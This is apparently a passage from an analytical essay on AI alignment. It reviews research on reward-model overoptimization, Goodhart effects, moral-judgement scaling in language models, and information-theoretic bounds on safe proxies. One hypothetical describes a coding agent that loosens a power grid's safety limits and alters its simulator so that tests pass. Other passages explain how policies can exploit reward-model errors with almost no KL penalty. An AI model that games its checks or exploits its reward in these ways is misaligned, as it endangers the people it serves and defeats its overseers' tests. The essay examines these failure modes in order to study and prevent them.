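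Part of Millidge's evidence is that developers often make a reward model by attaching just a single linear layer, or a small network, to a large language model. Since this works, the language model must already hold a lot of information about people's preferences in a form that is easy to extract. Millidge explains that humans love to discuss values, so a network trained to predict their text learns values mostly as a by-product. This is good evidence for the second premise, at least for the kinds of judgement that people write about. It is much weaker evidence about how the added layer will perform on outputs that a search has selected because the layer scores them highly.

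He also argues from human life that young children know what they want, even in new situations, long before they are good at getting it. Adults, he says, suffer mostly from not knowing what they want or being unable to achieve it, and only rarely from mistaking a bad situation for a good one. This seems about right for ordinary life, but few things in ordinary life are optimized against a person's judgement. When something is, people often misjudge it, as when they send money to fraudsters or lose their savings on slot machines designed to keep them playing. And a toddler's knowledge of what she wants would not be a good enough reason to give her an adult's powers.

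A more theoretical reason is that checking an answer tends to be much easier than finding one. Anyone with patience can verify a proof that took a mathematician years to discover. Millidge argues that it is likewise relatively easy to tell whether a hypothetical situation would be good, but very hard to find a path to it. However, a correct proof checker never accepts an invalid proof, however long someone searches for one that will fool it, and no judge of human values has that guarantee. Judging an outcome is also easy only after someone has worked out what the outcome is. A patient can easily say that she wants a drug that cures her and does no harm, but finding out whether a particular molecule does this takes years of trials.

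This asymmetry is still the best support for the fourth premise. If a system can always judge an outcome before it can bring it about, then by the time it can cause something strange, it can already tell whether people would want it. But even if the system's judgement is ahead on average, it can lag on particular options, and a search will settle on whichever achievable options the system still overrates.

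Millidge's remaining argument is that a system unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and avoid it, whereas a system unsure how to reach a goal still has to act. This caution shrinks the set of options the optimizer can choose from, so the same knowledge of values gives more protection. A cautious Outcome Pump would reject every future it wasn't confident was good, probably including the one in which the gas main explodes. But the rule works only as well as the system recognises its own ignorance, because it doesn't remove bad options that the system is confident are good. It also assumes that doing nothing is acceptable, which isn't true when someone's mother is inside a burning building, as in the Outcome Pump example.

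Near the end of his essay, Millidge makes two concessions. First, he accepts that reward models may have adversarial modes, which are inputs they wrongly score highly. He says a policy could find them if it had much more representational power than the reward model and optimized directly against it without regularization, such as a penalty for drifting from its starting point. He adds that such a gap in power is typical of current systems. This comes close to granting that the fourth premise fails for some realistic training methods. Second, he doesn't claim to know how to secure the third premise. He says it is trivial to give a value function to an agent that plans by predicting consequences, but he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in the parts of an agent that act from trained habit. His opponents often grant the second premise and attack the third. For example, *Some reasons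 alignment doesn’t generalise well* denies that the main obstacle is AIs being confused about what their supervisors want.

### How quickly models approach human judgements

Researchers can test the second premise by comparing models of different sizes. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, did this with the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people around the world about whom an autonomous vehicle should spare in an unavoidable accident. He generated 10,000 dilemmas that varied nine factors, such as the age and number of the people in danger and whether they were crossing legally. He gave these to 75 configurations of language models with 270 million to 1 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Models that reason at length before answering received only the first 5,000 dilemmas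 because they are slow.

For each factor Takemoto estimated how much changing it alone, say from old to young, changed the probability that a model would spare someone. This gives nine numbers for each model, m₁ to m₉, and nine for the human participants taken together, h₁ to h₉. The distance between model and people is

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²].

A model with D = 0 would give every factor the same weight as the average participant. Across the 75 configurations, the distance fell with model size S roughly as

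D ∝ S^−0.10.

Larger models therefore do come closer to human judgements, in line with the second premise, but the distance shrinks slowly. Making a model ten times as large cuts the distance by about 21% (a factor of 10^−0.10). Halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times (2^10) as large, and cutting it by nine tenths would take one ten billion times as large. The largest model in the study had about 3,700 times as many parameters as the smallest, and on the fitted curve its distance is only 56% lower.

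These extrapolations are sensitive to the exponent, which has a standard error of 0.01. Halving the distance would take about 550 times the size if the exponent were 0.11, and about 2,200 times if it were 0.09. When Takemoto controlled for model family, release date and extended reasoning, he got an exponent of 0.12, which lowers the figure to roughly 320. The fit had an R² of 0.50, so model size accounts for about half of the variation in distance (on a logarithmic scale), and models of the same size can differ a lot. The scatter was smaller among the larger models.

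Size is also only a rough measure of capability. Once Takemoto accounted for size, release date did not improve the predictions. This counts slightly against the second premise, because developers made models of a given size much more capable during 2024 and 2025, and those gains should have brought newer models closer to people. He warns that 95% of his models came from those two years, which leaves little time for a trend to appear. Extended reasoning, however, brought models closer to people, especially small models. It makes a model more capable without making it larger, so this result is more favorable to the second premise than the one about release dates.

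The test may also understate how fast value knowledge grows, because it measures the models' own choices rather than their predictions of people's choices. Suppose people in the survey favoured fit people over overweight people. A model trained to treat everyone alike would differ from them even if it could state the human average exactly, and making it larger wouldn't remove the difference. A better test of knowledge would ask each model what share of people would swerve.

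Pooling the human answers can also hide differences between countries. If being young raised a person's chance of being spared by 60 percentage points in one country and by 20 in another, a model that gave youth a weight of 40 points would match the pooled average but be wrong about both countries. Takemoto also asks why the larger models resemble each other. They may be converging on a moral profile that reflects the whole mixture of their training data, or they may only be becoming more consistent, and his data don't distinguish the two.

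### Decisive answers to ambiguous dilemmas

Newer models also answer moral questions more firmly than older ones. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models 302 dilemmas in which there is a reason to break a moral rule, for example when killing a gang's leader is the only way to save its hostages. They posed each dilemma 60 times, varying the format and the order of the options, and recorded how often the model chose to break the rule. The median was below half for 19 of the 22 models, whereas an earlier study with the same method had found that models broke the rule about half the time. For most developers, newer releases kept to the rules more strongly than older ones.

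A model can become more decisive on these dilemmas without gaining moral knowledge. The researchers took the dilemmas from a set chosen for its ambiguity. If 45% of people would kill the gang's leader, a model that does so half the time is off by 5 percentage points, while a model that refuses 95% of the time is off by 40. The decisive model would get full marks for identifying the more popular answer, but would do poorly at estimating how many people choose each one.

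Sauter and Schirmer compared the models with 132 people on 20 of the scenarios. They classed the answers to each scenario as rule-keeping, rule-breaking or ambiguous (40% to 60% either way), and counted how often a model and the people fell in the same class. GPT-4o-Mini, an older and fairly small model, matched people most often, at 65%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is newer and more capable, matched them 50% of the time. With only 20 scenarios, the margin of error is about 20 points either way, which is too wide to rank the models. Still, the results don't suggest that firmer answers are closer to human ones.

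False confidence would be especially harmful to Millidge's cautious system, which avoids outcomes whose value it is unsure about. If training makes a model more confident in its judgements without making them more accurate, it will be unsure about fewer of the outcomes it misjudges, and so will avoid fewer of them.

The researchers also rewrote the dilemmas in ways known to change people's minds. One version spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with family. Nearly every model became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. People did too, but they moved most when family was involved (12.2 points) and least when the benefits were spelled out (8.3 points), whereas most models responded most strongly to the benefits.

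If a model agreed with people about the original dilemmas, its judgements didn't necessarily shift where theirs did. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B agreed with people on only 35% of the original scenarios, but its shifts followed theirs fairly well when the suffering was vivid, with a rank correlation of 0.61. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the correlation was 0.09 when strangers became family. The samples are small too. Still, Sauter and Schirmer give a reason to doubt that success on one set of questions carries over to slightly different ones, and they cite earlier studies in which models' moral judgements were inconsistent across cultures and changed when somebody paraphrased the question.

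It is also unclear which human answers a model should match. Someone who would break a rule after reading about terrified screams might decide, on reflection, that the screams shouldn't have made a difference. A model whose answers shifted in the same way would have better knowledge of the values people express, but possibly worse knowledge of the values they hold on reflection.

### Average accuracy and the worst case

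These tests all measure a model's average accuracy on questions that a researcher chose beforehand, but an optimizer selects for options that the model overrates. So a model can do well on every such test and still make plenty of errors that a strong search can exploit.

Consider three reward models, each of which is wrong about one output in a thousand, and a best-of-n system that draws 1,000 outputs.

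- The first reward model's mistakes are all overratings that land at the very top of its ranking. The system will return a mistake whenever it draws one, which happens 63% of the time.
- The second makes mistakes that are spread evenly through the ranking. The system will return one 0.1% of the time.
- The third makes only mistakes that leave good outputs at the very bottom. The system will practically never return one.

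All three reward models are 99.9% accurate and indistinguishable on an ordinary test. In general, drawing n outputs and returning one can multiply the rate of mistakes by at most n, because no output becomes more than n times as likely to be returned as in a single draw. The first model comes near that limit. The fourth premise therefore depends on which mistakes remain. A reward model that errs by scoring outputs too low is much safer under optimization than an equally accurate one that errs by scoring them too high.

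Testing for rare mistakes by random sampling also takes many questions. If a model answers N randomly chosen questions without an error, a tester can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/N. After flawless answers to 10,000 questions, the size of Takemoto's full set, the error rate might still be 3 in 10,000. Gao and his co-authors used 60,000 draws. To keep the chance of drawing any misranked disaster below 1% over that many draws, the error rate would have to be below about one in six million. Confirming this would take around 18 million flawless answers, and even that calculation assumes that the test questions come from the same source as the options in the search.

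Data on human values usually don't cover all the options open to a system. The Moral Machine offers people two options, swerving and staying on course. A system told to reduce deaths at a town's crossings could also fence them off, which would prevent deaths there but keep children from getting to school. Knowing exactly how people weigh young lives against old ones wouldn't help it judge whether to build the fence.

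A model may also get familiar questions right by a method that fails on unfamiliar ones. Mitchell's column describes a researcher who grew suspicious of an image classifier's excellent results and found that it was using the time each file took to open. Pictures of different classes were stored in databases with slightly different access times, so on the researcher's own data this worked as well as recognising the pictures. But a search for the inputs that the classifier scored highest would have found slow files, whatever the pictures showed. Mitchell argues that many language benchmarks allow similar shortcuts, and that they test only very limited versions of the abilities they are named after.

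Optimists can fairly reply that unfamiliar options are often easy to judge. The fence is a strange way to prevent accidents, but its flaw is obvious once someone works out where the children were going. A capable model that reasons about consequences should catch many such cases, including ones no test contains. Yudkowsky's frozen head would be harder to judge, and it resembles neither the traffic accidents nor the hostage dilemmas.

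## How much precision a stronger optimizer needs in theory

In the earlier examples, a search with ten times as many draws needed errors to be ten times rarer, because every error was a disaster that the proxy ranked above every acceptable option. But the precision a stronger search needs depends greatly on the kind of error. A proxy may be a little wrong about every option, be enormously wrong about a few, or leave out something people care about.

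### A little wrong about everything

Suppose that each option has a true value V and a proxy score U = V + X, where the error X is independent of V. Let V and X follow normal distributions with mean zero and variances σ_V² and σ_X². Among options with proxy score u, the average true value is

E[V | U = u] = u · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²).

When the variances are equal, this is u/2, which is the half point of true score per point of proxy score that Gao and his co-authors described.

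Best-of-n returns the option with the highest U. The highest of n draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, m_n standard deviations above the mean, where m_n is about 3.24 for n = 1,000 and 4.86 for n = 1,000,000. The standard deviation of U is √(σ_V² + σ_X²), so the chosen option has an expected proxy score of m_n times that, and an expected true value of

E[V of the choice] = m_n · σ_V² / √(σ_V² + σ_X²).

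With equal variances, this comes to m_n/√2 standard deviations of the true value, so the expected true value is about 2.3 for n = 1,000 and 3.4 for n = 1,000,000. The proxy scores are 4.6 and 6.9, so the gap between score and true value grows from 2.3 to 3.4. Designers who expected the true value to match the score would be more disappointed by the stronger search, but also better off. A perfect proxy would have given them 3.2 and 4.9, and the noisy one gives 71% of that at every n.

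Bad results also become rarer. With equal variances, an option that scores higher on the proxy than a fraction p of all options has a 1 − p chance of being worse than average. The highest-scoring of n draws scores higher than n/(n + 1) of all options on average, so the chance that the system returns a worse-than-average option is 1/(n + 1), or about one in a thousand for n = 1,000 and one in a million for n = 1,000,000.

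To also stop the shortfall from growing, the designers would need only a modest gain in precision. Cutting the error variance by about 40% keeps the shortfall at 2.3 while n rises from a thousand to a million. For errors like these, a stronger search helps even if the proxy never improves, so safety doesn't require the optimists' fourth premise, that errors shrink at least as fast as optimization pressure grows.

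### Enormously wrong about a few things

Only about one in 3.5 million normally distributed errors is more than five standard deviations above the mean. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, so huge values are less rare. Financial returns are a familiar example.

Suppose the true value still follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x³ for every x above 1. An option could get a proxy score of 10 from a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or from a true value of 0 and an error of 10. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the option with a true value of 5 would be about 70 billion times as likely as the other. With the heavy-tailed errors, the option with a true value of 0 is about 17,000 times as likely.

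The table compares best-of-n under the two kinds of error. The heavy-tailed errors have a standard deviation of 0.87, so by that measure they are slightly smaller than the normal ones.

| Options drawn (n) | True value of the choice, normal errors | True value of the choice, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.04 |

The two proxies work equally well with ten draws, but with a million the heavy-tailed one is almost useless, because the search picks the option with the largest error, and that option's true value is close to average. Once the number of draws is large, halving every error in the heavy-tailed proxy offsets only an eightfold increase in draws, so offsetting a thousandfold increase would require every error to be ten times smaller.

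*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then selecting for ever higher proxy scores brings the average true value back to what it was with no selection. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for this, since the result is no worse than not optimizing.

They also examine whether the KL penalty in RLHF, which discourages the policy from drifting away from its starting point, protects against such errors. It may not when the tails are heavy. Suppose the reward has the same tail as before, so that the starting model scores above 1,000 points once in a billion responses, and training raises this to once in a hundred. The average reward rises by about 15 points, and the KL divergence is only about 0.15 nats. If the policy instead scores above a million points once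 in 100,000 responses, the average still rises by about 15 points, but the divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats. For a normally distributed reward with the same spread, a gain of 15 points would take at least 150 nats. With heavy tails, a policy can therefore reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no penalty. If the true value is light-tailed, it barely changes at such small divergences, so practically all of the extra reward is error.

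This proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both keep growing, which could allow the true value to grow too. Capping the reward also rules out the problem but can create others. For example, a stock-trading agent whose rewards had narrow limits would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

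To see whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, they examined two open ones, a small model based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. The small model's scores for random strings did too, but Starling's were ambiguous. The researchers then searched directly for text that Starling overrated. A policy that 1% of the time produced the best string they found would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward, which is very little for that much divergence. They searched only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible strings, but their results suggest that these models' errors are light-tailed.

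Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the KL penalty makes the true value grow without limit. Yet Gao's team found that too much optimization made language models worse. Kwa's team suspect that the errors aren't independent, and they give an example of how much this matters. Suppose a proxy is exactly right about options with a true value below −1 or above 1, but adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the options in between. The noise is light-tailed, and it averages zero for options of any given true value. But a very high score nearly always belongs to a middling option with large positive noise, because options whose true value is that high are far rarer. The paper gives the average true value in the limit as 0. It should be 1, since the better middling options are more likely to get very high scores. Either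 way, a stronger search eventually stops finding better options, whereas with independent noise it would keep finding them.

Whether a stronger search will help depends on the size and tail of a proxy's errors, and also on whether those errors fall on options whose true value is mediocre or bad.

### Leaving something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study proxies that leave out something people care about. They describe the world by L features, which for a recommender system might include ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. People want more of every feature, but resources are limited. The proxy includes only some of the features, and the system keeps reallocating resources to raise the proxy score.

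If this process settles down, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value, even though the objective doesn't reward lowering it. If one were still above that minimum, the system could score higher by reducing it slightly and using the freed resources to increase a feature that counts.

Suppose a hospital manager divides ten hours of staff time between treating patients (t hours) and cleaning wards (c hours). The true value is log t + log c, so each extra hour of either adds less than the one before. The proxy counts only treatment.

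- With 2 hours of treatment and 8 of cleaning, the true value is 2.8.
- With 5 hours of each, it is 3.2, the best possible.
- With 9 hours of treatment and 1 of cleaning, it is 2.2.
- With a hundredth of an hour left for cleaning, it is −2.3, and it has no lower limit as that time shrinks to zero.

Moderate pressure improved the hospital because it had started with too little treatment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in their recommender example, whichever two of the four features the proxy includes. They also prove that, under a certain condition, optimizing any proxy that omits a feature ends with true value below any given level, provided the omitted feature can get bad enough. Loosely, the condition is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, if each additional unit of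 a feature adds less value, relative to the resources it takes, than the one before.

Scoring treatment more accurately wouldn't save the hospital, but giving cleaning some weight would, even if that weight were far too low. With a proxy of log t + 0.01 log c, which undervalues cleaning a hundredfold, the manager gets the best score from about six minutes of cleaning, and the true value is close to 0. That is poor, but more optimization doesn't make it worse. If the proxy undervalues cleaning only tenfold, the true value is 2.1. This gives some support to the view that understanding offsets optimization, because a language model's training text mentions nearly everything people care about, and a rough weight on each thing may prevent the worst outcomes. However, the proxy must have diminishing returns, as the true value does. With a proxy of t + 0.01c, an hour of treatment is always worth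 a hundred hours of cleaning, so the manager stops cleaning altogether. People who compare responses for a reward model also can't account for effects they never see, such as a slow decline in a community's well-being.

### How many bits a safe proxy needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to quantify how much a safe proxy must convey about what people want. In their model, a designer gives an agent a proxy reward r̂. The agent learns exactly how its environment responds to every possible policy, then carries out the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both the proxy and the true reward r\*, which lies between −1 and 1, depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brings it about.

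They define catastrophe using two reference points. The contemporary value, V₀, is the best average true reward obtainable from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or about r\*. Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there. It achieves nothing, but it also leaves the world as it was. The primordial value, V̄, is the best average true reward obtainable by competently maximizing a reward function that carries no information about r\* or the environment. A superintelligent robot with a random reward function would do everything it could to maximize it, and the result might look nothing like the present world. They expect V̄ to be close to zero and V₀ to be well above it. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two.

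For example, suppose an energy company has a coding agent maintain the software that runs its grid, and rewards the agent for keeping outages low and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. To reduce outages, a very capable agent could loosen the limits and alter the simulator so the tests still passed, leaving the grid open to a catastrophic blackout. Catastrophe in this model comes from the agent's competence. An agent that made random changes probably couldn't get any of them accepted.

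Their Theorem 1 gives the least information about r\* that r̂ can carry if the agent is to perform at or above the threshold:

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ b), where b = V̄ + σ̄/2.

The left side is the mutual information, which measures in bits how much the proxy reveals about the true reward. If the designer conveys r\* in a message of fixed length, the message needs at least this many bits. On the right, σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximizes the best uninformed reward function, and D is the KL divergence between two biased coins,

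D(a ‖ b) = a log₂(a/b) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The remaining quantity, p, is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that fully understands the environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments that the designer considers possible. An outcome may have low attainability because it is hard to achieve in every environment, or because it is easy in a few and impossible in the rest.

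With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term b of 0.001, D is 0.5 · log₂(500) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.999), or about 3.98 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy must carry about 4 million bits.

A special case in the paper, worked here with the numbers above, explains why the two factors multiply. Suppose each outcome falls at random into one of a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable, and one outcome in a thousand is safe. The designer must fix the proxy before anyone knows which group that will be. The agent then learns which group it is and picks the outcome in it that the proxy ranks highest. For that pick to be safe half the time, the top-ranked outcome must be safe in about half of the groups. Raising the chance of this from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 4 bits per group, and because the groups are independent, information about one doesn't help with another, so the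 total is about 4 million bits. Concentrating on some of the groups doesn't reduce the total. Identifying a safe outcome with certainty takes about 10 bits, so doing that for half the groups would take about 5 million.

The answer depends very unevenly on the inputs.

| Threshold V† | Baseline term b | Highest attainability p | Least information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 4 million bits |
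| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.9 million bits |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 740,000 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 4 billion bits |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 | 4,000 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 in 2 | 8 bits |

The threshold is an average, so if every outcome is either safe (1) or not (0), a threshold of 0.5 allows unsafe outcomes half the time. Raising the threshold to 0.999 multiplies the precision requirement by only about 2.5. Attainability matters far more, and nobody has measured it for a real system.

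It is also unclear whether 4 million bits is a lot. A person's choice between two responses conveys at most one bit, so a designer who relied on such choices alone would need at least 4 million of them. But 4 million bits is only half a megabyte, about as much text as a novel. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent, including every future prompt and log entry, might take terabytes, and that the proxy would need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The terabyte figure may be too high, since it measures the information needed to describe an outcome in full. The proxy only has to pick out some safe outcome, which takes about 10 bits if one in a thousand is safe.

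The authors have since changed their definition of catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, call the earlier one problematic because it depends on what a competent agent with an unrelated goal would actually do, and this isn't obvious for a given environment. Their new upper reference point, the baseline value, is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The lower one, the orthogonal value, is the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with people's preferences. Formally, it is the one with the simplest probability distribution, meaning the shortest computer program, among those independent of r\*. Performance V is then catastrophic to degree η, a number from 0 to 1, if

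V ≤ η · (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) · (baseline value).

In one example, people have spent a long time building a city in the computer game Minecraft. The simplest distributions produce random blocks or empty air, so the orthogonal value is roughly the value of having no city. An agent that set out to harm the designer could do worse than that, for instance by shaping every building like a giant spider if the designer fears spiders. In a smaller example on a 48-by-48 grid, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so any performance of 3.9 or less is catastrophic to degree 0.5. The new definition is easier to apply, but Theorem 1 uses the old terms, so its bound doesn't automatically hold under the new definition.

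### What the bound assumes

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. If that were so, we could not infer anything from people's hatred of one explosion about how they would feel about another a metre to the left. Real values aren't like that, so Theorem 2 groups outcomes into clusters. All outcomes in a cluster have the same reward, and the rewards of different clusters are independent. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the attainability of the most attainable cluster.

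How much this helps depends on how attainability varies within a cluster. Marklund and colleagues consider the case where an agent that can reach one outcome in a cluster can reach them all. A cluster is then no more attainable than any of its members, and the bound doesn't change. Suppose instead that each cluster contains a million outcomes, each attainable with probability one in a million, independently of the others. At least one outcome in a cluster is then attainable 63% of the time, and the requirement drops from 4 million bits to about 6.

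The second picture seems more accurate for many things people want. If the stairs are on fire, a rescuer may still get the mother out through a window, and the son would be just as happy. One highly attainable cluster is also enough to shrink the bound to a few bits. "Things go on much as they would have without the agent" looks like a good candidate, since the agent can always do nothing. But the designer would still have to describe that cluster in a way that withstands a strong search, and an agent that never left it would be useless.

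The assumption that clusters are independent is also strong, because it means values have no overall pattern. If a program of a million bits could work out how people would judge any outcome, no proxy could contain much more than a million bits of information about those judgements, so a requirement of 4 million couldn't hold. The theorem is most convincing to someone who already thinks values are an enormous collection of unrelated facts.

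The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment, and the model assumes that the proxy is independent of that environment given r\*. Anything the agent learns later, even about people, improves its choice of policy but doesn't change the proxy, so greater capability only increases optimization pressure. The theorem therefore can't show that better understanding fails to offset stronger optimization, because better understanding can't change the objective in this model.

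A reward model built from a pretrained language model fits this assumption poorly. Its training text describes the world, including what is easy, hard or impossible in it, so the proxy will depend on the environment as well as on r\*. In the special case with a million groups, if the text narrowed the attainable group down to one of a thousand, the proxy would need about 4,000 bits instead of 4 million. The text also contains a great deal of evidence about what people value, which the designer doesn't have to write. This evidence is compatible with the theorem, which covers information about r\* from any source, but it makes 4 million bits seem easy to get, since such text runs to trillions of words.

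The authors say that their results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce. That seems too strong, given how developers build reward models. But they could fairly reply that training text describes the world people already know, and that a much more capable agent will find ways to reach outcomes the text hardly covers. For those outcomes, the proxy would still be a guess made in advance. How much of what people have written about familiar outcomes carries over to these new ones is an open question. If it carries over well, value knowledge reduces the number of bits that designers have to supply. If it doesn't, the theorem roughly applies to exactly the options that a stronger search adds.

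### Limiting the search or updating the proxy

Marklund and colleagues also prove that an imperfect proxy can be useful if the agent doesn't optimize it too hard. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Instead of simply maximizing the proxy, the agent chooses a probability distribution P over policies that maximizes

λ · (expected proxy reward) − KL(P ‖ P₀),

where P₀ is an even mixture of the best uninformed policies. The number λ sets the optimization pressure, and plays the role of 1/β in the RLHF formula. At λ = 0 the agent just picks one of the uninformed policies at random. The theorem states that for any information limit, however small, there is some proxy within the limit and some positive λ for which the agent does better on average than V₀. It requires only that some of the uninformed policies may turn out better than others.

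The proof uses a proxy equal to a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus independent noise, r̂ = ηr\* + noise, where η is a small positive number. When λ is tiny, the probability of each policy shifts in proportion to its proxy reward. The noise raises the probability of good policies as often as it lowers it, so its effects cancel on average and the effect of ηr\* remains. The true value therefore initially rises at a rate of η times the variance in true value among the uninformed policies. With η = 0.1 and two such policies worth 0.4 and 0.6, that rate is 0.001 per unit of λ.

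As the example suggests, the guaranteed gain may be very small. The theorem also doesn't cover every proxy, and it gives no method for finding the right λ, which is difficult without access to the true objective. For example, someone who saw only the mother's distance from the burning building would have preferred three million draws to 50, even though three million nearly always killed her. Developers already limit optimization in practice by penalizing drift from the starting model or by stopping training early. *Catastrophic Goodhart* shows that the first method can fail, because keeping drift small, as measured by KL divergence, doesn't limit the damage when errors are heavy-tailed. Any limit on optimization also gives up some of what a more capable system could have achieved. On this view, better knowledge of human values is useful because it lets designers safely allow more optimization.

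Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a different kind of limit, in which the system may raise its score only in ways that leave every omitted feature unchanged. Each gain in the proxy is then a real gain, provided the proxy assigns the correct value to the features it includes. But the designers would need some way to protect many features that they failed to list. Proposals that penalize any large change to the world are meant to avoid this problem, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect them to be hard to make robust.

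Their other remedy is for a person to look at the state of the world at regular intervals and write a new proxy that mentions the features that currently matter most for the resources they use. In the hospital, the manager would count treatment until treatment and cleaning hours were even, then stop or switch to counting cleaning. With small enough steps, this guarantees improvement, but only if the system doesn't destroy resources without any gain and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people can react. If it might destroy resources, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off at once. In their model, combining regular updates with protection for the omitted features leads to the best possible state.

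Marklund and colleagues also discuss updating, which they call online learning of human preferences. The designer could give feedback while watching the agent work, the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, or it could learn what the designer wants from the environment itself. Learning from the environment should be feasible because people have long arranged the world to suit themselves. They expect updating to reduce how much the designer must specify in advance, but leave open when it would prevent a catastrophe.

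In the special case with a million groups, if the designer can wait until the agent has learned which group is attainable, the proxy needs about 4 bits instead of 4 million. Updating the proxy is thus the clearest theoretical way that a system's growing understanding of people could keep pace with its growing power. But somebody has to judge an outcome before it happens, or at least while it can still be reversed, and the system must not interfere with the updates. A stronger optimizer can also do more between updates, and people may have no time to object, as with the Outcome Pump's regret button.

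## Experiments that vary precision and optimization pressure

Researchers can vary both the quality of a proxy and the optimization pressure on it, then measure the effect on the true objective. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this kind for language models. Because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score, the gold reward, as the true objective. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 comparisons labelled by this gold model. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

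One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-n with a 12-million-parameter proxy returned "A sponge" from ten draws and a muddled answer about tornadoes from 100. The proxy scored the tornado answer nearly four times as high as "A sponge", but the gold model scored it below the average response.

The gold reward, averaged over many prompts, first rose and then fell as optimization pressure increased. Researchers call the decline overoptimization because the proxy score keeps rising during it.

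### The two curves

Gao and colleagues found that a simple formula described the gold reward for each method. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, the gain in gold reward is

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it is

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

They fitted the coefficients α and β separately for each proxy. (This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty in RLHF.) They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

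In the best-of-n formula, αd is what the search gains and βd² is what it loses to the proxy's errors. The gold reward peaks where the slope is zero:

α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/2β.

Substituting this into the formula gives a peak height of α²/4β, at a KL divergence of α²/4β². If a better proxy halves β and leaves α unchanged, the peak is twice as high and occurs at four times the KL divergence.

If α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward peaks at 1.25, at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 draws. If β = 0.1, it peaks at 2.5, at a divergence of 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion draws. Halving β therefore makes far more search worthwhile. With β = 0.2, that much search would bring the gold reward back to zero, and any more would make it negative.

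For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), so its position is even more sensitive to β when α/β is large. If α/β starts at 3, cutting β by a tenth nearly doubles the KL divergence at the peak and makes the peak about a quarter higher.

### Larger reward models and larger policies

Two of the results support the view that understanding can keep up with optimization. As the proxies grew, β fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically, so each tenfold increase in size reduced it by about the same amount. Gao and colleagues think β mostly reflects extremal failures, in which optimization produces outputs unlike any the proxy learned from. These are the errors that optimists most need larger models to avoid.

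They also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. For both, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between the proxy score and the gold reward, although they had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner. The larger policy started with better answers and had less to gain. This was true with both a 12-million-parameter proxy and a 3-billion-parameter one.

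Together, these results suggest that larger models become better judges without becoming better at fooling a judge. But the second result compares policies at equal KL divergence, so it shows only that a larger policy does no more harm under the same optimization pressure. Developers with more capable systems and more computing power can also apply more pressure.

The curve for reinforcement learning also gives an estimate of how much updating the proxy helps. Suppose developers divide a training run into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each one. The final gold reward is then β·d·log k higher than without updates. If they also train for longer, the peak gold reward becomes k times as high. The estimate assumes that each new reward model scores the outputs of an already optimized policy as reliably as the first one scored ordinary outputs, an assumption the team didn't test.

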